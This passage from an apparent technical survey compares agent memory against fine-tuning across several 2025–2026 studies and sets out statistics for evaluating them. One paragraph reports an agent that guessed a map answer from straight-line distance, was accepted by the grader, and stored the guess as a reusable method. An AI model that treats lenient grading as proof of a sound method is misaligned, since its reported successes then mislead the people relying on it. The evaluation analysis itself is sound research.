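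In the retry baseline, the agent made up to three attempts and kept the first one it judged complete. It gained 4.7 points without notes or training, almost as much as the 5.2 points from putting procedures in the prompt. The full combination beat retrying by more than nine points, so extra attempts can't account for that result.

### How much of the training gain is practice?

In the placebo tests described earlier, random and shuffled notes did not help these agents. Wu and colleagues ran a similar control on training by shuffling the targets in the training data, so that a button's name might be paired with another button's position. This training changed the score of the one model they tested by no more than 1.1 points, so fine-tuning on similar-looking text was not enough to produce the gains.

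Another control trained each model only on its own successful attempts at types of task it could already solve. In five models, this came within 1.1 points of training on all the procedures. With Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, the full set of procedures added 0.9 points and the model's own successes added 0.6. Much of the small gain from putting procedures in the weights therefore seems to come from practice at types of task the model could already solve.

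The researchers ran this control only for procedures, which gained little from training. The same test on locators would be more informative, because training on them added 6.7 points. Without that test, readers can't tell how much of the gain came from learning where the buttons are and how much from practice at tapping accurately.

### Agents respond less to notes after training

Wu and colleagues also checked whether training on an item made its note redundant. They replayed steps of an attempt with and without a note and counted how often the agent's action changed. Before training, notes changed 42% of actions. The table gives this percentage for each kind of item before and after the model trained on it.

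| Kind of item | All items | Rarest third | Most common third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locators | 45 → 16 | 30 → 22 | 65 → 7 |
| Procedures | 33 → 22 | 29 → 22 | 38 → 22 |
| State facts | 42 → 18 | 30 → 22 | 57 → 12 |
| Lessons | 48 → 15 | 32 → 20 | 69 → 8 |

The drop is much larger for common items than for rare ones, which suggests that the trained model stopped responding to notes mainly when it had already learned what they contained, rather than becoming worse at reading notes in general. An evaluator could check this by training a model only on locators and then giving it notes about something else, such as state facts.

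The success rates fit this explanation for locators. Notes about locators added 1.8 points to the untrained model but only 0.1 after training, an interaction of −1.7. Notes about state facts added about 5.0 points before training and 3.5 after it. That interaction is similar, at −1.5, but most of the benefit remained. An operator would therefore have good reason to keep the state facts in the prompt after training and little reason to keep the locators.

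### Why do the studies disagree about lessons?

Putting lessons in the prompt helped the robot arm a great deal, but training them into the weights had no detectable effect. In the phone study, lessons worked slightly better in the weights than in the prompt. The two studies use the word "lesson" for different things, and their designs differ in other ways too.

| | Robot arm | Phone |
|---|---|---|
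| A lesson | The model's written account of an attempt | A failed action and the action that later worked |
| In the prompt | Text with a camera image | One line of text |
| In the weights | The model learns to write the lesson before acting | The model learns to prefer the action that worked |
| Baseline for training | An adapter that learned the same actions without the lessons | The untrained model |
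| Model size | 31 billion parameters | 7 to 8 billion |
| Size of the test | 100 attempts per condition | 1,106 tasks for each model and seed |

Sample size explains part of the disagreement, because the robot study could easily have missed a training benefit as small as those on the phone tasks. But chance can't explain the memory gain of at least 26 points in every comparison on the first robot task.

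The difference in model size probably does not explain it either. Wu and colleagues tested procedures with Qwen3-VL models of 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, which gained 1.5, 3.6 and 5.5 points when given their own procedures as notes in the prompt. The larger models also gained more from training on the procedures, so the prompt's advantage over training grew less, from 1.8 to 2.7 to 2.8 points. These results are for procedures, not lessons, but they don't suggest that a 31-billion-parameter model would gain much more from the prompt than from training just because it is larger.

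The images and the training method are more likely explanations. A picture of a similar scene may help the robot arm more than any written description, and the adapters never trained on those pictures. The phone agents trained directly on choosing between two actions, while the robot adapters trained on repeating a lesson and then an action. The adapters could therefore learn to write sensible advice without learning to follow it.

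Tu's alternative explanation is that the phone lessons may be general rules, which suit the weights, while the robot lessons were corrections for particular situations. The phone data do not support this well. Lessons had a state-conditionality of 0.53, nearly as high as state facts, but still tended to work better in the weights. The common and rare lessons also had almost the same state-conditionality and differed instead in how often they recurred, yet one kind worked better in the weights and the other in the prompt.

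Recurrence might also explain the robot result. The cube's position can fall anywhere in a continuous range, so a precise correction for one position will rarely fit another attempt. Tu did not measure this, but an evaluator could sort the robot lessons by how often similar starting positions recur, then test each group in the weights and in the prompt. The same experiment should include retrieval with only text and with only images, as well as training that uses the images or teaches the model to choose between a failed action and a successful one.

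### What may suit each route

Frequent items may be better learned through the weights because the model gets more practice at them. To test this, Wu and colleagues copied each procedure eight times in the training data, which cut the prompt's advantage on procedures from 4.2 points to 0.8. Raising the learning rate tenfold cut it only to 3.3. Whether the weights or the prompt works better for an item therefore depends partly on how the model is trained, and an evaluator who trains only once on each rare item may underestimate what the weights could learn.

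Items that apply only in certain situations suit the prompt because the harness can check the situation before showing them. When Wu and colleagues retrieved notes by the task description alone, ignoring what was on the screen, scores fell by 3.9 points for procedures and 3.4 points for state facts. The notes were the same, so most of their value came from being shown at the right moment.

Which model produced the experience also matters. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 3.6 points from reading procedures written from the attempts of GUI-Owl-8B, a model from another family, but lost 7.5 points when it trained on them. The loss was larger when the two models would have acted differently in the same situation. A model can get new information from a note without imitating another model's habits. Tu's adapters and the main phone experiments avoided this problem by training each model on experience from the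 same base model.

Prompts also have an advantage when experience is scarce. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on streams of related tasks, such as software issues from one repository, in four environments. The agent made 16 attempts at each new task before learning from any of them, and only those attempts counted towards its score. Its average success rate was 28.8% without learning and 49.4% with past trajectories in the prompt, the largest gain from any single way of learning.

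Each environment had only 21 to 44 tasks, so there was little data for training the weights, while a trajectory in the prompt could help on the next task. Mirtaheri and colleagues matched the tasks, their order and the source of feedback, but each agent learned from its own attempts. This is closer to real use than a fixed pool of experience, but part of the gain may come from collecting more successes.

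Putting experience in the weights is risky if it will soon be out of date. Wu and colleagues trained phone agents on one version of a set of apps and tested them on a newer version. The outdated training lowered success by 8.4 points, while notes about the new version raised the untrained model's success by 3.3. Trained agents given the notes scored 2.7 to 12.7 points below the untrained model with the same notes. When the old training and new notes called for different actions, agents followed the note in 52% of cases involving rare items and 43% involving common ones. An operator who expects an app to change therefore can't count on a new note to override what the agent learned about the old version.

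## Methods that train and retrieve at once

Some systems train a model with notes from its past attempts in the prompt, and keep rewriting the notes as the model changes. The goal may be an agent that makes better use of its memory, as with ExpRAG-LoRA, in which case the gain should appear when the memory is attached. Other systems aim for an agent that no longer needs the memory, which is why PATS withdraws its notes before deployment. The gain should then remain when the evaluator removes the memory.

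Better use of memory shows up as a positive interaction. To show that an agent has learned to do without its memory, the evaluator also needs $S(P,0)$, the score of a model that had the same training but with no notes in its prompt ($P$ stands for plain training). If practising with notes left their lessons in the weights, $S(1,0)$ should be close to $S(1,1)$ and higher than $S(P,0)$. A small drop in score when the notes are removed is not enough evidence, because an agent whose notes never helped would also lose nothing without them.

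### Three systems and their four scores

*RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) trains an agent with GRPO. After each practice attempt, the agent writes a lesson for its memory bank and estimates how much of the task it completed. This estimate adds to the reward. Only half the attempts at each task have retrieved lessons in the prompt.

*EvolveR* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a question-answering agent two search tools, one for facts and one for principles that the agent wrote after earlier questions. According to the abstract of a later version, *From Interactions to Principles*, training reinforces behaviour that retrieves and applies useful principles. The gain should therefore appear mainly when memory is on.

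In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) keep the acting model frozen. They train a second model, the reflector, which reads a few of the actor's attempts and rewrites the actor's system prompt.

The table gives success rates in percent, or exact-match accuracy for EvolveR.

| System and test | Neither | Memory only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
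| RetroAgent, Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop | 0.8 | – | 77.1 | 82.3 |
| EvolveR, Qwen2.5-3B, average of seven question sets | 13.4 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 38.2 |
| Trained reflector, Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld cooling tasks | 13.3 | 42.4 | 13.3 | 49.2 |

In the last row, as with Auto-Dreamer, the training gain is zero by design.

### RetroAgent: did the lessons enter the weights?

Removing the lessons lowered RetroAgent's score by 5.2 points. A version that did not train its reflections dropped only 2.1 points, from 78.9% to 76.8%. Zhang and colleagues take these small losses as a sign that the weights have largely absorbed the feedback, but their other experiments make this doubtful. The table compares agents on WebShop, all without lessons in the test prompt.

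| Training | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.9 |
| GRPO with discounted returns | 74.7 |
| GRPO with discounted returns and the progress reward | 79.7 |
| RetroAgent, reflections not trained | 76.8 |
| RetroAgent, reflections trained | 77.1 |

RetroAgent also uses discounted returns, a different way of totalling the reward over an attempt, and these account for most of its ten-point lead over ordinary GRPO. The agent trained with the progress reward but without lessons scored 79.7%, higher than either version of RetroAgent when tested without its memory. The standard deviations over three runs are as large as 3.1 points, so practising with lessons may have slightly helped or hurt, and there is no evidence that it left anything useful in the weights.

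Zhang and colleagues also point out that removing the lessons made no difference with three attempts per task. But ordinary GRPO solved 97.1% of tasks within three attempts, so this comparison could hardly have shown a loss.

The results support the claim that lessons help the trained agent on its first attempt. Without a score for the untrained model with lessons, nobody can tell whether training made the agent better at using the lessons.

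### EvolveR: a baseline without the search tool

EvolveR reports all four scores, but the 13.4% comes from a model that answered directly, with no search tool. The other agents could look up facts. Taken at face value, the interaction is

$$38.2 - 34.0 - 35.7 + 13.4 = -18.1.$$

The researchers did not test a proper baseline, which would keep the tool for finding facts and remove only the principles. The nearest published figure is 27.0%, from the same untrained model with documents retrieved for it. Using that figure would shrink the interaction to −4.5. The interaction would turn positive if the proper baseline scored above 31.5%, so its sign is uncertain without that test.

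The results still support two smaller claims, that principles added 4.2 points to the trained agent and that reinforcement learning added 2.5 points to an agent that had principles. It is less clear whether the principles also improved the weights. The agent trained with principles scored 34.0% when tested without them, compared with 32.5% for reinforcement learning that never used principles. But the 32.5% matches the score of Search-R1, a separate search agent, so the 1.5-point gap may come from other differences between the two systems.

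In another experiment, accuracy rose from 30.1% with 4,213 stored principles to 41.0% with 45,083. Wu and colleagues measured this during training, so the weights changed as the bank of principles grew. Testing one set of weights with banks of different sizes would show how much the extra principles affected accuracy.

The same problem affects their comparison of principles from different writers. The 3-billion-parameter agent scored 38.2% with principles it wrote itself and 37.0% with principles written by GPT-4o-mini, but each version of the agent had also trained with the bank it was tested with. Testing each version with the other's bank would separate the effect of the principles from the effect of training.

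### Training the writer of the notes

Shalev and colleagues train their reflector with GRPO. The reflector reads a system prompt and three or five attempts the actor made under it, then proposes eight new prompts. The harness replays the same tasks under each proposed prompt, and the average success rate is the reward. In the final test, the reflector has ten rounds to improve the actor on task types that neither model has trained on, with new tasks in each round.

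On ALFWorld's cooling tasks, an untrained reflector that read three attempts raised the actor's success rate from 13.3% to 42.4%, and training the reflector raised it to 49.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from adding the reflector, while training it added 6.8 points. Across six task types and two batch sizes, the trained reflector outperformed the untrained one in 11 of 12 comparisons.

The gain over the initial prompt is less certain. Each reflector's score comes from the best of its ten prompts, chosen on the same tasks the researchers report, while the initial prompt's score is an average. On tasks that place two objects, the initial prompt averaged 27.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. If the variation is roughly normal, testing it ten times and keeping the best result would give about 38% by luck. The untrained reflector reached 34.6% and the trained one 42.5%. Comparing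 the two reflectors is fairer because both had ten chances, but measuring what either adds requires a second set of tasks.

The reflector's skill also carried over unevenly. After training on MiniHack, a set of grid-world games, a reflector that read three attempts did worse than the untrained one on all six ALFWorld task types, while one that read five attempts did better on four of the six.

### SkillRL and the unfamiliar prompt

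SkillRL trains agents with retrieved skills and keeps the skills at test time. Other researchers have twice measured how much of its score a SkillRL agent keeps when the skills are removed. In the PATS experiments, a 7-billion-parameter agent kept 93% and a 1.5-billion-parameter agent kept 66%. In *EDGE*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter agent kept 82.9%.

SkillRL does not name the benchmark behind the 82.9% figure, but the result would be poor on either ALFWorld or WebShop. With skills, the SkillRL agent scored 88.2% on ALFWorld and 76.7% on WebShop. Keeping 82.9% of those scores would leave it at 73.1% or 63.6%, below the 82.1% and 70.1% that plain GRPO reached. These tests support the claim that skills help an agent trained with them, but not the claim that training improved its use of skills.

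An agent tested without its memory can score below one trained without memory, either because its weights learned less or because the prompt no longer looks like the ones it practised on. The second problem likely affects EvolveR, whose reward includes credit for searching its stored principles, so the agent learns to expect a reply. When Wu and colleagues blocked that search, their 1.5-billion-parameter agent fell from 51.0% to 21.8% on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, although it could still look up facts. Losing general advice on how to answer trivia questions is unlikely to cause a 29-point drop by itself.

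An evaluator can run four checks to tell the two explanations apart.

| Check | Result if the prompt is unfamiliar | Result if the weights lack the lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Put irrelevant notes of the usual form in the prompt | Much of the score returns | The score stays low |
| Test easy tasks that the plainly trained agent solves without notes | The score drops here too | The score drops mainly where notes matter |
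| Read the logs | Calls to the missing memory, malformed actions, answers before any search | Well-formed attempts with poor choices |
| Train briefly on prompts without notes, using unrelated tasks | The score recovers quickly | The score recovers little |

The irrelevant notes are the easiest check, and ExpRAG-LoRA shows why it works, since that agent did better with the wrong trajectories than with an empty bank. Testers who use the brief training should give the plainly trained model the same extra updates, in case those updates help any model. Developers can also avoid much of the problem by leaving notes out of half the practice attempts, as RetroAgent does, so that the agent is familiar with prompts both with and without notes.

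### EDGE: distilling only where experience helped

EDGE also splits its practice attempts in half, and uses the split to decide what to train on. For each task, the agent makes four attempts with one retrieved note and four without it. The estimated gain from the note is the difference in average reward:

$$\Delta = \bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}.$$

If $\Delta$ is positive, all eight attempts enter the GRPO update. The agent also learns from the note by context distillation. The harness computes how likely each token in the attempts made without the note would have been with the note in the prompt. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the note towards those. If $\Delta$ is zero or negative, the harness discards the attempts with the note and uses the other four for an ordinary GRPO update.

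With only four attempts with the note and four without, the gate makes many mistakes. If the agent succeeds half the time either way, the attempts with the note will still come out ahead in 36% of cases, and the agent will train on a useless note. A note that lowers success from 60% to 40% would pass 17% of the time. Xie and colleagues derive a limit on how often a harmful note can pass, but for this note the limit is 85%, so it offers little protection. The gate can reduce bad lessons on average, but it is not a reliable test of any one note.

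Even this rough filter seems to matter a great deal. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld.

| Version | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 82.1 |
| EDGE | 90.4 |
| EDGE without removing outdated notes | 86.7 |
| EDGE without distillation | 83.6 |
| EDGE without the gate | 72.3 |

Without the gate, practising with notes was worse than never using them. Xie and colleagues attribute this entirely to distilling poor notes. But the gate also decides which attempts enter the GRPO update, so removing it may have harmed that update too.

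EDGE kept 96.0% of its score after its notes were removed. This percentage can mislead, because plain GRPO, which has no notes to lose, would keep 100%. The absolute scores are more useful, but it is unclear from the main results whether EDGE's 90.4% was measured with notes in the prompt. If it was, and if the 96.0% applies to ALFWorld, EDGE would score 86.8% without notes, and its lead over plain GRPO would be 4.7 points instead of 8.3. That would still be better evidence of learning from notes than RetroAgent offers, because EDGE would beat plain GRPO even without its notes.

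### ENGRAM's test for removing memory

An operator may want to retire part of a memory bank as the agent learns. In ENGRAM, which both trains on stored experience and retrieves it, Yang and colleagues make this decision separately for each skill:

1. The harness labels every stored record with a skill, such as choosing a product's size and colour on WebShop.
2. It picks skills that the agent has nearly mastered or that a stronger teacher model has demonstrated at least twice.
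3. It reserves some successful records as test items, called probes, and trains a LoRA adapter on the others.
4. The new weights attempt the probes without retrieval.
5. The original weights attempt the same probes with retrieval from the full store.
6. The harness compares the two scores and decides whether to release the skill's records.

It releases them only if the skill contributed valid training examples and both of these conditions hold:

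$$A_{\text{new, no memory}} - A_{\text{old, memory}} \ge \delta, \qquad A_{\text{new, no memory}} > \alpha.$$

Here $A$ is the share of probes that the model gets right. The margin $\delta$ can be negative, which allows a small loss. The floor $\alpha$ prevents release when both models do badly. If a skill passes, most of its records move to an archive that the agent cannot search, and the agent handles that skill with the new weights alone. The agent still retrieves notes for other skills.

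Yang and colleagues tried this on HotpotQA with 600 records, five skills and a floor of 50%. Three skills passed. On a fourth, the new weights did worse than the old weights with retrieval. On the fifth, they did better but fell below the floor. The harness then archived 331 records and kept 269. The next table compares this with other ways of removing records, using held-out questions. F1 measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one.

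| Removal | Records left | F1 | Change in F1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 71.1 | |
| After the release test | 269 | 70.9 | −0.2 (−0.6 to 0.2) |
| Random | 269 | 67.6 | −3.5 (−3.9 to −3.1) |
| Immediately after training | 13 | 66.8 | −4.3 (−4.6 to −4.0) |

All four versions used the same trained weights, so the differences between them come from removing records. Random removal left as many records as the release test did but lost 3.3 more points, which is good evidence that the probes identified records the agent could do without. The intervals cover variation between questions but not between training runs.

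The release test asks whether training can replace memory. It does not measure how large either gain is. In the notation of the four-way comparison,

$$S(1,0) - S(0,1) = T - M,$$

so training and memory gains of 30 points each give the same result as gains of two points each. The test also leaves out $S(1,1)$, and the operator who removes a memory gives up $S(1,1) - S(1,0)$. In the ALFWorld results given earlier, the new weights alone beat the old weights with retrieval, so a release test on those scores would pass with a margin of zero. Yet the full system scored 5.2 points higher than the new weights alone. An operator who wants to know what removal will cost should also test the new weights with the memory attached.

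For tasks with several steps, the probes check whether the model picks the recorded action, so they can reject a different action that would also work. A test may also use very few probes. In one WebShop example, the harness released records after both models matched all three recorded actions, which a model that is right half the time would do one time in eight. The probes' records may also remain in the store that the old model searches, which favours the old model and makes the test stricter than necessary.

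### When training repeats

An agent that keeps learning repeats this process many times. Chen and colleagues followed web-search agents for three rounds. In each round, the agent attempts tasks, a language model turns the attempts into notes, and the agent with notes becomes the teacher for the agent without them. The trained agent then starts the next round, with new notes.

As described earlier, the gains from task-specific (instance-level) notes faded after one round, while those from general (principle-level) notes lasted better. The contents of the notes suggest why. In samples of each kind, 74.4% of the task-specific notes named a website or address, and 93.9% contained text specific to one question. Only 3.7% stated a reusable strategy, compared with 84.0% of the general notes.

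Even general principles did not always prevent a collapse. The table shows percent accuracy on WebWalkerQA, whose questions require browsing websites. The agent is Qwen3-4B, all the notes are principles, and training uses the teacher's successful attempts. The teacher saw either the same notes throughout an attempt or a new selection at each step. The memory-on tests use the notes from the same round.

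| Notes for the teacher | Test | Untrained | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Qwen, same throughout | No memory | 16.6 | 21.0 | 18.7 | 8.5 |
| | Memory on | 18.5 | 19.9 | 9.0 | – |
| Written by Qwen, selected at each step | No memory | 16.6 | 29.0 | 28.5 | 30.0 |
| | Memory on | 18.5 | 32.1 | 31.3 | – |
| Written by DeepSeek-V4, same throughout | No memory | 16.6 | 25.9 | 31.0 | 12.8 |
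| | Memory on | 25.9 | 28.1 | 14.1 | – |
| Written by DeepSeek-V4, selected at each step | No memory | 16.6 | 30.6 | 30.7 | 33.1 |
| | Memory on | 25.9 | 31.5 | 34.6 | – |

After round 2, the agent trained with DeepSeek's notes shown throughout had its best no-memory score so far, 31.0%, and a developer who ran only that test would have continued. But its memory-on score had halved to 14.1%. The agent with notes acts as the teacher, supplying the training attempts for the next round, and after that round the no-memory score fell to 12.8%. With Qwen's notes shown throughout, the memory-on score also collapsed one round before the worst fall in the no-memory score. Both agents whose teacher got a new selection of notes at each step stayed stable. Four runs are too few to prove the mechanism, but it makes sense that training on a weaker teacher's attempts would make the agent worse.

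A memory-on test by itself would also mislead. With DeepSeek's notes selected at each step, the first round gives a training gain of 14.0 points, a memory gain of 9.3, and an interaction of

$$31.5 - 30.6 - 25.9 + 16.6 = -8.4.$$

Notes added little to the trained agent's score on WebWalkerQA, so its score with memory on mostly reflects what it learned in training. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, the same notes lowered its score from 29.8% to 22.6%. This differs from the result for the phone agents described earlier, where notes had less effect after training.

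The source of these gains is not entirely certain. The main text describes the teacher as the student model with notes, but an appendix lists DeepSeek-V4 as the writer of teacher attempts. If the appendix is right, some of the gain in the DeepSeek runs may come from a stronger model's skill. The Qwen runs are safer evidence, because Qwen wrote and selected its own notes, and the stable version still improved from 16.6% to 30.0%.

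Testing after one round can also make the wrong training method look better. After round 1, the student reached 35.0% when the teacher corrected the student's own attempts, and 30.6% when the student trained on the teacher's attempts. By round 3, the first method had fallen to 31.5% and the second had risen to 33.1%, though this final gap is small enough to be chance.

Notes can go out of date within a single training run too. When Xie and colleagues kept EDGE's bank of notes fixed, the notes helped at first but lowered the success rate after about 100 updates. The memory gain would therefore have been positive if measured at the start of training but negative by the end.

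The no-memory and memory-on tests therefore have to be repeated after every round, on the same held-out tasks. Because a round usually changes the notes as well as the weights, two more tests help to locate a fault:

| Weights | Memory | What the test reveals |
|---|---|---|
| New | None | Whether the agent has kept what it learned |
| New | New bank | Whether the agent can teach the next round |
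| New | Previous bank | Whether a change in the memory-on score comes from the new notes |
| Original | New bank | Whether the new notes help a model that has not trained on them |

If either of the first two scores drops by more than the usual variation, the developer can return to the previous weights and bank before the next round trains on worse attempts. The developer also needs to be able to restore archived records, because a skill that passed ENGRAM's release test in one round may weaken as the model trains on other skills. Yang and colleagues have not yet tested how long their release decisions remain valid. Rerunning the probes after each update would show when to restore the records.

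## Repeated runs, task order and sample size

Two runs of the same agent on the same tasks rarely get the same score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents without memory ten times each on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent and its settings. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens, then worded its plan for finding some code slightly differently, and only one of the runs succeeded.

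Such an accident affects only the current task unless the agent writes notes, which carry its effect into later tasks. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to check whether a drive from Pittsburgh's airport to a university takes under an hour. The map website gave no route, so the agent guessed from the straight-line distance and answered yes. The grader accepted the answer, and the agent stored this way of guessing as a good fallback method. The earlier the method entered the memory bank, the more often the agent retrieved it in later map tasks.

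Runs can therefore drift far apart. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), which studies errors in a store that an agent writes for itself, each run ends up either keeping an error or getting rid of it, instead of settling near the middle. If the runs split evenly, their average describes none of them.

### The Salesforce re-evaluation

Ye and colleagues at Salesforce retested ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), two memory methods whose banks grow during the test. AWM turns successful attempts into short step-by-step workflows and puts all of them in the prompt. They ran both methods on WebArena, VisualWebArena (website tasks that involve images) and SCUBA (tasks in customer-management software). GPT-5-mini performed the tasks and wrote the notes, and the harness gave it the true outcome of each task. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three complete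 runs. The shuffled rows give one average for each of two random task orders.

| Condition | WebArena (812 tasks) | VisualWebArena (910) | SCUBA (267) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.8 | 54.9 | 29.7 |
| AWM, default order | 54.1 | 54.5 | 28.0 |
| ReasoningBank, default order | 56.3 | 55.6 | 31.1 |
| AWM, shuffled | 49.1, 49.8 | 52.4, 52.9 | – |
| ReasoningBank, shuffled | 49.8, 50.7 | 56.0, 56.4 | – |

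In the default order, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points on WebArena, which could easily be chance (p = 0.23). That average combines a 7.0-point gain on shopping tasks with a 4.6-point loss on map tasks.

Part of the problem is that newer models solve more tasks without memory. On 684 WebArena tasks, GPT-5-mini solved 55.3% without memory, while the original ReasoningBank experiments reached 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and memory. But the harness was also new. When Ye and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in it, ReasoningBank raised the score from 49.0% to 51.0%, compared with 46.7% to 53.9% in the original experiments. So the newer model can't be the only reason for the smaller gain.

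Memory also seemed to make the results noisier. The three benchmarks have 12 groups of tasks, which gives 24 comparisons for the two methods. The standard deviation across runs was higher with memory in 17 of them, and more than 50% higher in 11. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst run grew from 4.4 to 7.8 points with ReasoningBank.

However, three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If memory had no effect on the spread and scores varied roughly normally, the standard deviation would still rise by more than 50% in about seven of the 24 comparisons. The evidence is weaker for other models. ReasoningBank increased the spread in seven of 12 comparisons with GPT-OSS-120B and in five of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Memory probably increased the spread for GPT-5-mini, but it may not do so in general. Either way, the differences between runs were often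 larger than the gains from memory.

### Task order

WebArena's default order follows the task numbers, and the early tasks tend to be easier. In two of the three sequences that Ye and colleagues plotted, the agent without memory solved about 75% of tasks at the start and under 40% after task 150. They suggest that the benchmark's creators began with easy tasks. An agent working in this order can fill its memory with notes from successes before it reaches the hard tasks.

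When the tasks were shuffled, ReasoningBank's 1.5-point gain on WebArena became an average loss of 4.5 points. Its score on GitLab tasks fell from 59.3% to about 46%. On VisualWebArena, however, ReasoningBank did slightly better with shuffled tasks.

The no-memory agent was tested only in the default order. Order should not matter to an agent without memory, provided the harness restores the websites between tasks. If it does not, edits made during one task could make a later task harder for any agent. Running the no-memory agent in the same shuffled orders would test for this.

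Ye and colleagues blame some of the loss on notes written without enough information. The note writer was not told that the agent could only use a browser, so it kept recommending programming interfaces. It also misread vague tasks. When asked to "show me something" for teeth grinding on a shopping site, the agent gave medical advice, failed, and stored a lesson about asking for a patient's history.

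The researchers then gave the note writer clearer instructions, error messages from the browser, and the grading rubric for each finished task. These additions raised ReasoningBank from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second. They recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling, but the agent still did worse than with no memory. Real users seldom supply a grading rubric, so the gain may be smaller in practice.

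Some methods are less sensitive to order. In *Dynamic Mixture of Latent Memories for Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a trained memory method ranked first whether it learned mathematics, science or code first. That test reordered whole subjects rather than shuffling individual tasks. *EASE* (2026) tests order better by running the same 120 ALFWorld tasks in six orders, each starting from an empty store.

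Shuffling the test tasks makes sense only when memory grows during the test. If the memory is frozen, the evaluator should instead shuffle the practice tasks used to build it.

### What counts as one run

For an agent with memory, one run means starting with an empty memory bank, building it and then testing the agent. Testing one finished bank ten times measures the noise in the test, but another bank built the same way might help more or less. For a trained agent, one run includes the whole training process.

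*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates these two kinds of repetition. Its agents learn from sequences of five trading episodes. After each episode, the harness freezes the memory and tests the agent on separate episodes, with and without the memory. Repeated tests of one frozen memory measure noise in the agent's actions, and runs on different sequences measure how much the learning varies. Losses of earlier skills came mostly from a minority of sequences, so an evaluator who ran only one or two could miss them.

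Training results also vary between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained one LoRA recipe three times, changing only the random seed, and found a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), most standard deviations over three training seeds were between one and three points, but one reached 6.9. Three runs can also give similar results by chance. On two tasks in *CRAX* (2026), a set of reinforcement-learning tests, the interval from 20 runs was wider than that from three.

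When the weights and the memory both change, the evaluator has to repeat the whole process. *MLToolBench* (2026) does this for SPICE, which combines reinforcement learning with a bank of solutions, by having each of three training runs update its own bank. SPICE beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 20.8 points on familiar kinds of task and 5.0 on unfamiliar ones, and its worst run beat the other method's best on both. If two methods were equally good, three runs of each would still have a one in ten chance of every run of one beating every run of the other, so the size of the gap matters as well as the ranking. All the runs also began from the same fine-tuned model, so their spread doesn't include variation from that earlier training.

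### How many tasks does a test need?

Suppose each cell of the four-way comparison has its own $n$ independent tasks, and the agent solves about half of them. Each score then has a variance of $0.25/n$. A training gain or memory gain combines two scores and an interaction combines four, so their standard errors are

$$\text{SE}_{\text{gain}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.25}{n}}, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{interaction}} = \sqrt{\frac{4 \times 0.25}{n}}.$$

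With 100 tasks per cell, the standard error is 7.1 points for a gain and 10 points for an interaction. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, or 14 and 20 points respectively.

Evaluators usually plan for 80% power at the 5% level. This means that a test has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the planned size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. The number of tasks per cell is

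$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, V}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the effect to detect and $V$ is the variance from one task, 0.5 for a gain and 1 for an interaction. Detecting 10 points takes about 392 tasks per cell for a gain and 784 for an interaction. Halving the effect quadruples both numbers.

Few published tests are that large. On the NAVER Labs study's 61 hard tasks, the interaction between training and memory was −14.7 points for Ministral. A simple interval calculated from the four success rates runs from about −36 to +6, so the result is compatible with the two reinforcing each other slightly.

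Related tasks make the true standard error larger. Software issues from one repository, for example, may all be hard for the same reason. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for groups of related questions could triple the standard error. Resampling whole repositories instead of individual issues accounts for these groups.

### Using the same tasks in every cell

Running the same tasks in every cell reduces the error, because a hard task lowers all four scores and much of its effect cancels out. McNemar's test uses this to compare two cells, counting only the tasks on which they differ. In an invented test of 200 tasks, suppose 80 succeed with and without memory, 70 fail both ways, 35 succeed only with memory, and 15 succeed only without it. Memory adds 10 points, and the test statistic is

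$$\chi^2 = \frac{(35 - 15)^2}{35 + 15} = 8,$$

which gives p ≈ 0.005. The paired 95% interval for the gain is about 3 to 17 points. Treating the same results as two unrelated sets of tasks would give 0 to 20.

For an interaction, the evaluator can calculate a difference for each task,

$$d_i = y_i(1,1) - y_i(1,0) - y_i(0,1) + y_i(0,0),$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the agent solved task $i$ in that cell and 0 if it failed. The average of the $d_i$ is the interaction. A paired bootstrap draws tasks at random, with replacement, keeps each task's four results together, and recalculates the average. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the averages give the interval.

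*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that on many benchmarks, pairing roughly halves the variance of a difference between two models. The table applies that rule to tests with success rates near 50%. For the interaction, it also assumes that results in all four cells are equally correlated.

| Effect to detect | Gain, different tasks | Gain, same tasks | Interaction, different tasks | Interaction, same tasks |
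|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 98 | 49 | 196 | 98 |
| 10 points | 392 | 196 | 784 | 392 |
| 5 points | 1,568 | 784 | 3,136 | 1,568 |

Attempting each task several times also makes smaller differences detectable. In Miller's example with 198 questions, using ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the agent's behaviour and can increase the differences between questions.

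### Why more tasks cannot replace more runs

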